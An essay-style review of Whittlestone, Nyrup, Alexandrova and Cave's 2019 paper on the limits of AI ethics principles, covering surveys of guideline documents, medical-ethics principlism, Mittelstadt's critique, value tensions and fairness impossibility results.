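# Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave on the limits of AI ethics principles

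## The AI principles of 2017 and 2018 and the paper that assessed them

AI ethics principles are short general statements of the values that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy or benefit to humanity. Companies, governments and professional societies began to issue many of them in 2017 and 2018. In January 2019, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge presented an assessment of these principles at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Whittlestone came from behavioural science, and the other three are philosophers by training. Their paper, *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), argues that agreeing on principles is a useful start, but that the principles are too general to guide decisions in concrete cases and conflict with one another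 when people apply them. It concludes that the field should study these conflicts, which it calls tensions, and work out how to resolve them.

Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave use "AI ethics" in a practical sense, modelled on the ethics of hospitals and medical research. They have in mind companies writing their own guidelines, professional bodies with codes of conduct, standards organisations, legislators, and the researchers who advise all of these.

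The paper has a longer companion, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (the roadmap report), which the Nuffield Foundation published in February 2019. The foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on social policy, had recently set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body for research and public deliberation on data and AI. According to the project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the foundation commissioned a review of existing work on AI ethics to inform the institute's strategy. Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave wrote the report with Kanta Dihal. They read over 100 academic papers and 20 policy documents and held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts. They found that people used the central terms loosely, paid too little attention to conflicts between values, and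 had limited evidence about what the technology does and what different groups of the public think of it. The conference paper makes the full case for studying these conflicts.

### What the lists contained

Whittlestone and her co-authors looked at eight sets of principles, starting with the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. These came out of a conference on beneficial AI, and several thousand researchers and others signed them. Thirteen of the Asilomar principles concern ethics and values, and they vary a lot in ambition. Under one, an AI system involved in a judicial decision "should provide a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority", which is specific enough for a lawyer to work with. Under another, headed "Shared Benefit", AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is harder to disagree with but also harder to apply.

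Around the same time, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, issued seven narrower principles about algorithms, including a right to redress and a duty to record where data came from. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence followed in February 2017 with nine guidelines, the last of which requires AI itself to abide by them. A draft of the Montréal Declaration, whose principles include solidarity and prudence, appeared in November. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also sets technical standards, published its general principles in December: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency, and awareness of misuse.

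Three more sets date from 2018. The Partnership on AI, whose members include many of the most prominent technology companies, published tenets that its members agree to uphold. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, suggested five principles for a code that could apply across industries and perhaps countries. The fifth would deny AI any autonomous power to "hurt, destroy, or deceive human beings". Google published its principles in June.

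The lists overlap heavily. Nearly everyone wanted AI to serve the common good, to do no harm to people or their rights, and to respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi suggested in 2018 that many of the lists can be reduced to five principles. They took four from medical ethics, where the textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made them standard. *Autonomy* means respect for people's own decisions, *beneficence* means doing good, *non-maleficence* means avoiding harm, and *justice* concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. They added the fifth, *explicability*, for AI. It requires that people can understand how a system works and that someone answers for what it does. According to a table of earlier reviews in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Floridi and his colleagues derived the five from 47 principles in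 six documents.

Whittlestone and colleagues see value in these principles. In their view, principles condense a complicated subject into a few points that an engineer and a civil servant can both understand. They win public commitment to shared values and can give those values more weight when an institution makes decisions. Professional codes, international standards and laws can build on them, and the public can see from them what researchers and companies have committed to. Cave was blunter when the roadmap report came out. In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, he welcomed the interest from companies and governments but warned that the lists "risk distracting from developing measures with real bite", such as regulation.

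### How deep the agreement went

Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave called the overlap between the lists encouraging. But they left open whether it was a deep consensus that many groups had reached independently, or a shallow one that arose because the groups had "read similar papers and built on the work of one another".

The roadmap report's footnotes offer some evidence on whether the eight groups worked independently. Some of its authors attended the Asilomar conference and helped develop the principles there, some had been involved in the IEEE's initiative, and some gave evidence to the House of Lords committee. Their research centre was a member of the Partnership on AI. A single centre in Cambridge therefore had links to the makers of four of the eight documents. Giving evidence to a committee is very different from drafting its conclusions, and membership of a partnership proves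 little, but together these links suggest that the eight groups were not working in isolation.

Agreement can also be shallow when people endorse the same word but mean different things by it. Most of the later research bears on this, and nearly all of it consists of collecting documents and counting what is in them.

In June 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena published the best known count, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. They collected 84 documents, including all eight from the Cambridge paper, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were dignity, in 13, and solidarity, in 6. No principle appeared in every document. Their main finding was a global convergence on the top five, though issuers in the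 United States and Britain accounted for 34 of the documents, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

The same study found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. For transparency, the most popular principle, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limitations of a system, and others the investments behind it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The study counted a document towards transparency whether it called for code disclosure or promised better communication.

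Later studies covered more documents. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, collected 200 documents from 37 countries, using two public inventories of guidelines and a web search. They identified 17 recurring principles and judged most of the documents non-binding and superficial about practical application. A separate analysis, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, covers 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022 and also uses 17 principles. It reports transparency at 82.5%, reliability at 78%, fairness at 75.5% and children's rights at only 6%. Because the numbers of documents and principles match, it may well be a second reading of much the same material, although it counts 46 countries.

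*Ethics Without Teeth?* (March 2026) extends the record to 2025. It examines 54 declarations, 45 of them national and 9 from international bodies such as the OECD and the G7. The abstract reports "universal adoption" of fairness, accountability, privacy and societal well-being, each at 100%. That figure comes from an index of regions, which counts a principle as dominant in a region if more than half of the declarations there include it. In the study's own regional figures, fairness appears in 75% of the European declarations and privacy in 50%, which, on a strict reading, is below the threshold. One researcher did all the coding, marking each principle as present or absent. This is a reasonable way to see which principles governments list, but it shows very little about whether they agree.

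#### Who leaves what out

Averages over all documents also hide differences between the groups that write them. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, of which 14 came from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. They found 49 principles across the guidelines. For some of these principles, the table gives the share of each group's documents that contain them.

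| Principle | Public | Expert | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86% | 93% | 83% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Non-maleficence | 71% | 86% | 42% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 71% | 43% | 8% |
| Sustainability | 57% | 36% | 17% |
| Dignity | 43% | 50% | 0% |
| Freedom | 71% | 64% | 0% |

The groups agree on privacy but differ on principles lower in the ranking, most strikingly on freedom. It appears in 10 of the 14 public documents, 9 of the 14 expert ones and none of the 12 private ones. Its absence from the private documents brings it down to 47.5% overall, short of the majority that reviewers often look for when they name the "core" principles of AI ethics. Rudschies and colleagues therefore object to choosing core principles by frequency, because any large group can then keep a principle off the list by leaving it out of its own documents, whatever the principle's ethical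 importance. They add that companies tended to choose principles for which a technical fix or a law already existed.

The sample has only twelve company documents, and the researchers chose it by judgement and in English only. Five of the companies also endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom and dignity, so they did not leave these values out entirely. But the difference between ten out of fourteen and none out of twelve is hard to put down to chance. An organisation can easily include the word "fairness", so its presence is weak evidence of commitment. It is more informative when a whole class of authors leaves out a word that others treat as basic.

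#### What a count of words can establish

The results depend heavily on the counting rule. In *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues used software to analyse the full text of 436 documents. Words built on "fair" appeared in 72% of them, but only 78 documents, or 18%, remained when the researchers filtered for the keywords that Jobin and colleagues had listed for justice and fairness. Trust ranked eighth of eleven in the 2019 count but first in this one, with 279 documents. This may be because "trust" and "trustworthy" had become stock words by then, and a program, unlike a human reader, cannot tell a commitment from a phrase in the introduction. The software also discarded every term shorter than three letters, including "AI".

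Software is better at showing which words appear together. Gornet and colleagues found three broad vocabularies in the documents: one technical, one regulatory, and one about business and innovation. When they looked only at documents on transparency, this division did not change. They conclude that the term "transparency" had spread through every kind of document and that writers now use it indiscriminately. This is a kind of agreement, but it suggests that the word no longer distinguishes one position from another.

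The table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* shows earlier reviews arriving at anything from three to ten principles. How many principles the reviews share depends on how they are compared. Rudschies and colleagues looked at which principles each of four reviews called core, and found that only justice and fairness was core in all four. Gornet and colleagues looked for any theme that appeared in a partly overlapping group of reviews, and found five that were in every one: privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety.

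The surveys also confirm one another less than their number suggests, because their samples overlap. Gornet and colleagues found that the sample of Jobin and colleagues includes 18 of the 21 documents they list for a well-known review by Thilo Hagendorff, and all six that Floridi's group used. Gornet and colleagues' own collection includes only documents that some earlier review had cited, and *Ethics Without Teeth?* likewise chose its national declarations for their prominence in earlier comparisons. When transparency again ranks near the top in a new survey, this is partly because the survey covers some of the same documents.

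The evidence suggests that the agreement between the documents is shallow, because they use the same terms but interpret them differently and leave out different things. Whittlestone and colleagues, however, doubted whether the lists were independent, and a larger sample can't resolve that doubt. A hundred lists copied from one another would produce the same percentages as a hundred written independently. Telling the two cases apart would require finding out who drafted each list and which earlier lists the drafters had in front of them.

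## The argument that principles cannot guide action by themselves

Whittlestone and colleagues' central argument is that an engineer given a list of principles would still have to work out what to do with it, even if every group behind such lists had arrived at the same values independently. To be useful in practice, they argue, principles have to be action-guiding, meaning specific enough to guide someone's decision in a concrete case where several considerations compete. In their view, most AI principles fall short because the principles are too general, conflict with one another, and mean different things to different groups. Principles therefore can't guide anyone until someone explains how they apply in particular situations and how to balance them when they conflict.

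### Generality, conflict and interpretation

All the lists include some promise that AI will serve "social good" or "the benefit of humanity". Whittlestone and colleagues think nearly everyone can agree to such phrases because they carry "few if any real commitments". A socialist and a libertarian could both accept them and then build very different systems. A designer can use general principles as a checklist, for instance as a reminder to consider privacy, but can't learn from them how much privacy is enough. This complaint applies to many of the principles, but not to the Asilomar principle on judicial decisions.

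The example of conflict comes from the House of Lords committee that also proposed the five-principle code. In a separate recommendation, the committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast this requirement with algorithms that diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but can't necessarily explain how. (The study they cite has "prognostication" in its title, so it seems to be about forecasting how patients will fare, but this doesn't weaken the argument.) If such an algorithm were reliable enough and saved enough lives, all its users might agree that it was worth having without a complete explanation, but the committee's rule would still forbid deploying it.

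These first two reasons are compatible, though they seem to be in tension. A principle that commits nobody to anything can't conflict with anything, but conflicts appear once someone works out what it requires in a given case. More specific wording therefore makes a principle less general but exposes its conflicts. The Lords rule, for example, conflicts with medical benefit only because it is so definite.

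Whittlestone and colleagues use "fairness" and "justice" as examples of terms that people interpret differently. One person may call a lender fair if it applies the same test to every applicant, while another looks at who gets the loans. Whittlestone and colleagues regard some of these differences as legitimate, and add that groups who define a value the same way may still give it different weight. They suggest, for example, that more individualist cultures may put more weight on personal privacy than more collectivist ones.

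Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that high-level principles can look like the outcome of a debate about how to develop AI when they are "simply postponing it". In the published proceedings, this charge closes the whole discussion of the limits of principles, but in the version on the conference website it applies only to phrases like "the benefit of humanity". The narrower charge is easier to defend, since the Lords rule, for example, doesn't postpone anything.

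### What the Lords committee had already considered

Whittlestone and colleagues say that the committee's rule "masks" the tension between using algorithms for social benefit and keeping them intelligible. This is unfair to the House of Lords committee, whose report *AI in the UK* (2018) discusses the tension over several pages. It compares decision trees, which are fairly easy to understand, with deep neural networks, which can be more accurate given the right data but whose developers can't always tell what led to a decision. Chris Reed, a professor of commercial law, told the committee that a lack of transparency in advance may be acceptable where the benefits to society are large and any loss can be compensated, but not where fundamental rights are at risk.

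The committee then sided with transparency. It wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". In the sentence after the one Whittlestone and colleagues quote, it accepted that some uses of deep neural networks might have to wait until "alternative solutions are found". The committee knew it was making a tradeoff, even if one disagrees with its choice.

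UK ministers disagreed in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, that transparency was prohibitively difficult in some cases, such as deep learning, and that it had to be balanced against the good that AI does. So by June 2018, seven months before the Cambridge paper, two public bodies had recognised the same conflict and disagreed about which value should take priority. This supports the claim that principles conflict in practice, but it also suggests that pointing out a conflict may not do much to settle it.

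Whittlestone and colleagues concede that whether a medical algorithm fails the test depends on how one defines a full and satisfactory explanation. The committee thought explanations should vary with the audience. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it took a certain route, while an accident investigator needs far more detail. If a doctor needs only the main factors behind a diagnosis, some opaque systems might pass, which would make the conflict less severe.

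### The same dispute in medical ethics

Medical ethicists had argued about this decades earlier. In 1990, eleven years after Beauchamp and Childress first published their textbook, the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked its approach of guiding decisions by a few general principles. They named it "principlism", a label its supporters later adopted. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025) recount in *AI Ethics beyond Principles* that Clouser and Gert held that the four principles are not guides to action at all and are "merely names" for loosely related things to consider.

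Whittlestone and colleagues borrow two points from Clouser and Gert's attack. A principle of justice leaves the person applying it to decide what is just, and agreement on principles can hide moral disagreements that people would do better to spell out. They don't adopt Clouser and Gert's further objection that the four principles have no systematic relationship to one another, which leaves nothing further to appeal to when two of them conflict. Clouser and Gert wanted an overarching moral theory to supply that relationship, but Whittlestone and colleagues neither offer such a theory nor call for one.

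Its own position is closer to that of Beauchamp and Childress, who conceded that principles are not enough and held that people must also *specify* and *balance* them. Specifying a principle means narrowing it for a kind of case. For example, respect for autonomy becomes a rule that surgeons obtain informed consent, and then a further rule for patients who arrive unconscious. When two principles conflict, people balance them by judging which matters more. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, places this approach in the tradition of the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose principles hold in general but can be overridden, and describes specification as the widely adopted answer to the charge that principles are indeterminate.

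Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that people cannot simply deduce a working rule from a principle. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement involves a new moral decision that needs its own justification, so agreement on the principle does not extend to the rule. On this view, the fact that many lists of AI principles include fairness doesn't support any particular rule about hiring or lending.

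Others in medical ethics preferred to begin with cases. In 1988, Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, which starts from paradigm cases, where the right answer is fairly clear, and reasons about harder ones by comparison. Whittlestone and colleagues call this a moderate view because it uses principles alongside cases, whereas they cite the philosopher Jonathan Dancy as giving principles no weight. Medical practice seems to support the moderate view. According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely use high-level principles explicitly in clinical decisions. They rely more on precedents and their institutions' policies, though they often use vocabulary that comes from the principles.

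### Whether narrow principles bind anyone

Whittlestone and colleagues write that only narrower, more specific principles are likely to be useful in practice. They give the example of industry commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Such a commitment guides action, and people can use it to hold a company to account, but Whittlestone and colleagues admit that it is relevant to only one sector and has many dissenters.

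Google's record since then is a good test. In 2018, as Green (2021) recounts in *Technology Ethics in Action*, journalists revealed that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Employees protested, and the principles Google published that June included a pledge not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 Google replaced this specific pledge with a more general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

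The pledge did some of what Whittlestone and colleagues expected. Because it was specific, everyone could see what Google had given up, which would have been much harder with a promise to benefit humanity. But the company had written the pledge itself and needed nobody's consent to delete it. Even while the pledge was in force, it needed interpreting, because software that picks out objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself but may be used by people who do.

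Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a different difficulty in 2026. The company wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

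Both commitments were specific enough to tell a company which work to turn down. But Google faced no sanction that could make it keep its pledge, and Anthropic faced a penalty for insisting on its own commitment. Specific wording makes a breach visible, but whether anyone is penalized, and who, depends on who has the power to impose penalties and what they want.

### Mittelstadt's rival diagnosis

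Mittelstadt sees the main weakness in the institutions around the principles. He agrees with much of the Cambridge argument, including the point that vague words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide political conflict. But he thinks principles worked in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

He first argues that doctors broadly share the goal of promoting the patient's health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and in a private company their main duty is to shareholders. Balancing values then becomes a competition between interests instead of a joint search for the right answer.

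Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association has revised its code since 1847, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to formal research ethics. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of what makes a good developer. Medicine also turns principles into practice through tested methods such as ethics committees, licensing and the review of hard cases. Techniques exist for building values into software, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

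The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. A professional body like the ACM can do little more than expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. That result alone could be explained by vague wording, but he also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct, which found that they had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

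If Mittelstadt is right, stating conflicts more clearly won't be enough. A company that knows exactly how its product trades privacy against convenience can still choose whichever is more profitable. He therefore focuses on institutions, proposing binding accountability structures, independent audits, and possibly licences for developers of high-risk systems.

*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (2024) defends principlism against Mittelstadt by arguing that the four principles rest on a common morality that everyone shares, so they apply to recommender systems and risk scores as well as to surgery. This may be true, but Mittelstadt mainly doubts that AI developers have the institutions to make the principles effective. He could grant that the principles are universal and still have this doubt.

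### Principles as part of a professional culture

A better defence is that principles can be useful without giving instructions. Teachers repeat "do no harm" because it shapes how doctors see their work, even though it tells medical students nothing new and won't settle an argument about assisted dying. Respect for autonomy had a larger effect, since it helped to displace the older attitude that the doctor knows best. A doctor who believes in it will make sure that the patient understands the treatment, rather than just get the consent form signed. On this view, talk of fairness and explainability could in time change attitudes in a field that prizes efficiency and scale. Defenders of this view still want formal rules, but think the rules would work better after such a change.

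Vagueness doesn't defeat this argument, because a principle can influence people's habits without deciding any case. But the evidence comes mostly from medicine, so the differences Mittelstadt identifies between medicine and AI matter here too. Medical students train together, join one profession and risk their standing in it if they flout its norms. It is less clear who would put similar pressure on people working in AI. A word can also spread without changing anyone's habits, as may have happened with "transparency".

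This defence does not contradict Whittlestone and colleagues, who also see value in principles. Some later writers have counted them among the critics of ethics washing, which Green defines as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. The conference paper never mentions ethics washing. It argues that vague principles postpone a debate, which can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. Cave's warning that the lists of principles could distract from regulation is closer to the criticism of ethics washing.

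Mittelstadt's objection applies at least partly to the paper. Whittlestone and colleagues don't expect good intentions to be enough, since they say that standards, codes and ultimately regulation must formalize principles. But they say very little about who would enforce these rules, or against whom. They judge a principle by whether it can guide action, and guidance helps only people who want to follow it or have to.

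## The proposal to identify and resolve tensions between values

Whittlestone and colleagues propose that researchers study the conflicts that appear when people apply existing principles. They don't try to write better principles themselves. They define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals, "whether apparent, contingent or fundamental", in which it seems necessary to give up one to realise the other. A conflict therefore counts as a tension even if someone later finds a way to realise both.

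They give four reasons for studying tensions. The main one is that a tension is more concrete than a principle but more general than a single case. Their example is the collaboration between Google DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital, where the goal of using AI to diagnose acute kidney injury earlier conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. Other hospitals are likely to face the same conflict, so lessons from one case can inform standards for the rest. Studying tensions also brings disagreements about values into the open, including those about what a word like "fairness" means. It shows where a new technical or legal solution would help most. Finally, it exposes gaps in knowledge, such as what must be given up to protect privacy with current methods, or which trade-offs different groups would accept.

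### The four central tensions

Whittlestone and colleagues single out four tensions, and in the roadmap report they illustrate each with a hypothetical case. Two concern society as a whole. *Accuracy* can conflict with *fair and equal treatment*. In the example, a court adopts an algorithm to estimate who will reoffend. The algorithm is highly accurate on average, but among people who don't reoffend, it labels black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. *Personalisation* can conflict with *solidarity and citizenship*. In this case, an insurer forecasts each customer's medical, educational and care needs so precisely that people with good prospects see no reason to keep paying for public services.

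The other two tensions concern individual lives. *The quality and efficiency of services* can conflict with *privacy and control over one's own data*. For example, a hospital short of money might give a company its patient records in return for a diagnostic tool. Patients can't give meaningful consent to this because nobody can predict how the company will use the data. *Convenience* can conflict with *self-actualisation and dignity*. An all-purpose assistant might translate, answer scientific questions and produce art on request, so that its users stop practising these skills.

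This list of tensions isn't meant to be complete. To find more, Whittlestone and colleagues start from a list of values and ask what might get in the way of each one, so they still need the principles. They suggest asking who loses when most people gain, which short-term benefits have long-term drawbacks, and how a system that serves each person well affects people collectively. For example, a health algorithm might advise individuals against vaccination and so damage public health. In the conference paper, they also ask where future AI could strengthen or threaten the same value, depending on how it develops.

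### How to resolve a tension

The method begins by classifying the conflict. In a *true dilemma*, the values themselves conflict, so no solution can remove the conflict. The roadmap report's example is Antigone, who can't both bury her brother and obey the king. A *dilemma in practice* arises from current limits in technology, knowledge, time or resources. In a *false dilemma*, another option already exists, as when a company says it must sacrifice privacy without having studied other ways to reach its goal.

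The right response depends on the kind of tension. In a true dilemma, decision-makers have to make a trade-off and accept less of one value. In a dilemma in practice, they can use the technology now and make a trade-off anyway, or hold it back and invest in research that might serve both values. Whittlestone and colleagues note that this choice is itself a tension between short-term and long-term interests, and that decision-makers can do some of each. In a false dilemma, they should take the option that people have overlooked.

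The boundary between the last two kinds is unclear. In the roadmap report, delay is both one of the overlooked options that make a dilemma false and one of the two responses to a dilemma in practice. If the option to delay makes a dilemma false, almost any practical conflict without a deadline is a false dilemma. The Royal Free case could be either kind. According to the newspaper coverage that Whittlestone and colleagues cite, the hospital broke data protection law when it shared the records of 1.6 million patients. If it could have followed the law and still built the tool, at least part of the dilemma was false.

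Cost-benefit analysis is the obvious tool for trade-offs. It converts every cost and benefit to one scale and checks whether the total is positive. Whittlestone and colleagues accept it as one input, because it is transparent and produces useful data, but warn against relying on it alone. Values are vague and hard to measure, and the numbers can obscure controversial judgements about what matters. Putting a price on something can also change how people feel about it.

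Whittlestone and colleagues prefer public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through a controversy. The participants should consider all the affected interests and look for trade-offs that respect people's rights. The result may be imperfect, but people should be able to defend it in public. When they wrote, such exercises existed in environmental and medical policy but were not yet well established for AI.

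### A conflict that engineering can't remove

The roadmap report treats the conflict between some definitions of fairness as fundamental, and simple arithmetic shows why. In an invented example, a court uses a risk score on two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, the score flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable in each group.

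In group A, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them, and because these make up 70% of the group's flags, it must flag 500 people in total. The other 150 flags are wrong, so the score wrongly flags 30% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and 90 others, so it wrongly flags 12.9% of the 700 people who don't reoffend. People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

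Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so the FPR in group A must be 7/3 times the FPR in group B.

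Better engineering narrows the gap but doesn't change this ratio. If both of the 70% figures rise to 95%, the false positive rates fall to 5% and 2.1%. An engineer could also make the two rates equal, but only by making something else unequal. For instance, lowering group A's rate to 12.9% with the same PPV would require the score to identify only 30% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 70% of group B's.

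In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. They wanted a score to mean the same thing in each group, reoffenders to get the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to do so too. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and can all approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

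The roadmap report's court illustration draws on a real dispute of this kind, over a commercial score called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both were right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equally reliable labels had to come with unequal error rates.

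Whittlestone and colleagues therefore picked a poor example of a tension between accuracy and fairness, because COMPAS mainly shows a conflict between two kinds of fairness. More accuracy would help. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that for scores that are right on average at each level of risk, the net violations of the fairness conditions, suitably weighted, add up to a total set by the score's accuracy and the groups' makeup. This total is the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. A fix that keeps accuracy the same therefore only moves unfairness from one kind to another, and a fix that lowers accuracy increases the total.

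The theorems don't show how large the conflict will be in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities between groups and found many models that were roughly fair on several measures at once. The theorems also assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, some rules can satisfy both of the conflicting conditions, so even a true dilemma depends on what one holds fixed.

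### Accuracy and explainability

Whittlestone and colleagues called the conflict between accuracy and explainability a practical one. They considered it an open question how far anyone has to choose between the two. Recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on the kind of model and on what counts as an explanation.

For data in tables, such as medical or credit records, interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a model that adds up one curve per variable, so anyone can see what each variable contributes. On a scale where 1 means the model always ranks a positive case above a negative one, the black box scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched black-box models on some datasets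 and fell slightly behind on others.

For language models, the trade-off is much worse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most of their internal connections set to zero. The sparsest kept about one in a thousand. The parts of these models that performed simple coding tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could work out some of them step by step. But sparser models were also less capable. Larger models eased the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues thought sparse models would probably never match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists scaling and the high cost of training as obstacles.

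There may also be a limit that research can't remove. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system in a complex environment can't both perform well and have an explanation that is short enough to understand and completely faithful to everything the system does. Roughly, the length of the explanation plus a measure of the system's prediction error can't fall below the complexity of the correct outputs. A short output can't be very complex, so the limit matters for systems that write essays or draw pictures, but hardly at all for one that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis.

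The "practical" label is fairly accurate for the medical algorithms that Whittlestone and colleagues had in mind. For a chatbot, the tension may be a true dilemma if users demand a complete explanation, but it is still practical if they only demand a partial one.

### Objections

One objection is that the method identifies conflicts without giving a rule for settling them. Once the court in the invented example knows that it can't equalise everything, it still has to decide which inequality to accept. Whittlestone and colleagues would reply that this is a political decision that shouldn't be left to a formula. That's reasonable, but it means the method is mostly a way of preparing for a decision. It also relies heavily on public deliberation, and they don't say what should happen when the participants still disagree at the end.

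Another objection is that talk of trade-offs can make deployment look inevitable. People discussing how much privacy to give up for a diagnostic tool have already half accepted the tool. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, takes up a related worry from the scholars Ruha Benjamin and Leila Marie Hampton, that technical talk about bias or fairness can entrench unjust institutions. For example, one algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs. It underestimated the needs of black patients because the health system was already spending less on them. Nobody would find that problem by weighing accuracy against fairness, since the algorithm was predicting cost instead of need.

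Whittlestone and colleagues can answer part of this criticism. They list holding a technology back as an option, and they mention rejecting some kinds of automation outright. But the roadmap report sets aside solutions that involve "radical political or technological transformation", which excludes some answers that critics like Benjamin and Hampton might want to discuss. Nyrup later suggested that decision-makers should have to ask whether a technology targets the right problem.

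In *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, Canca (2020) argues that some conflicts disappear once people separate ends from means. She treats autonomy, justice, and doing good while avoiding harm as core principles, valuable in themselves. She treats privacy, transparency and explainability as instrumental principles, valuable only as ways to protect the core ones. For example, judges and defendants need a risk score to be explained so they can question it and check that it is fair, but drivers don't need an explanation from software that optimises a car's energy use, so dropping explainability there is no real sacrifice.

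This is a useful test for false dilemmas, but hard cases remain. The two kinds of fairness in the court example both belong to justice, so the test can't separate them. Canca's example of a real dilemma is a diagnostic system for a dangerous, contagious disease, where asking for proper consent would take time and lead to deaths. Privacy still matters in that case, as part of autonomy. People also disagree about which values are only means. Nyrup points out that some see privacy as part of a good life and others see it as a means to one.

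### Later procedures for weighing principles

Five years after the Cambridge paper, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, found that there was still no generally agreed framework for handling trade-offs. They compare five approaches:

- Pick the dominant value and let it win. This is quick, but it leaves no room for balance and can amount to ethics washing.
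- Allow some infringement of a value to reduce a specific risk, then add safeguards. A bank might collect face images to stop impostors and protect the images with extra security.
- Map the design options before building. In an illustrative login system, adding face data to voice data raises accuracy by 10% but costs privacy.
- Score each option on several criteria, weight the scores and rank the results.
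- Specify and balance the principles, as in medical ethics.

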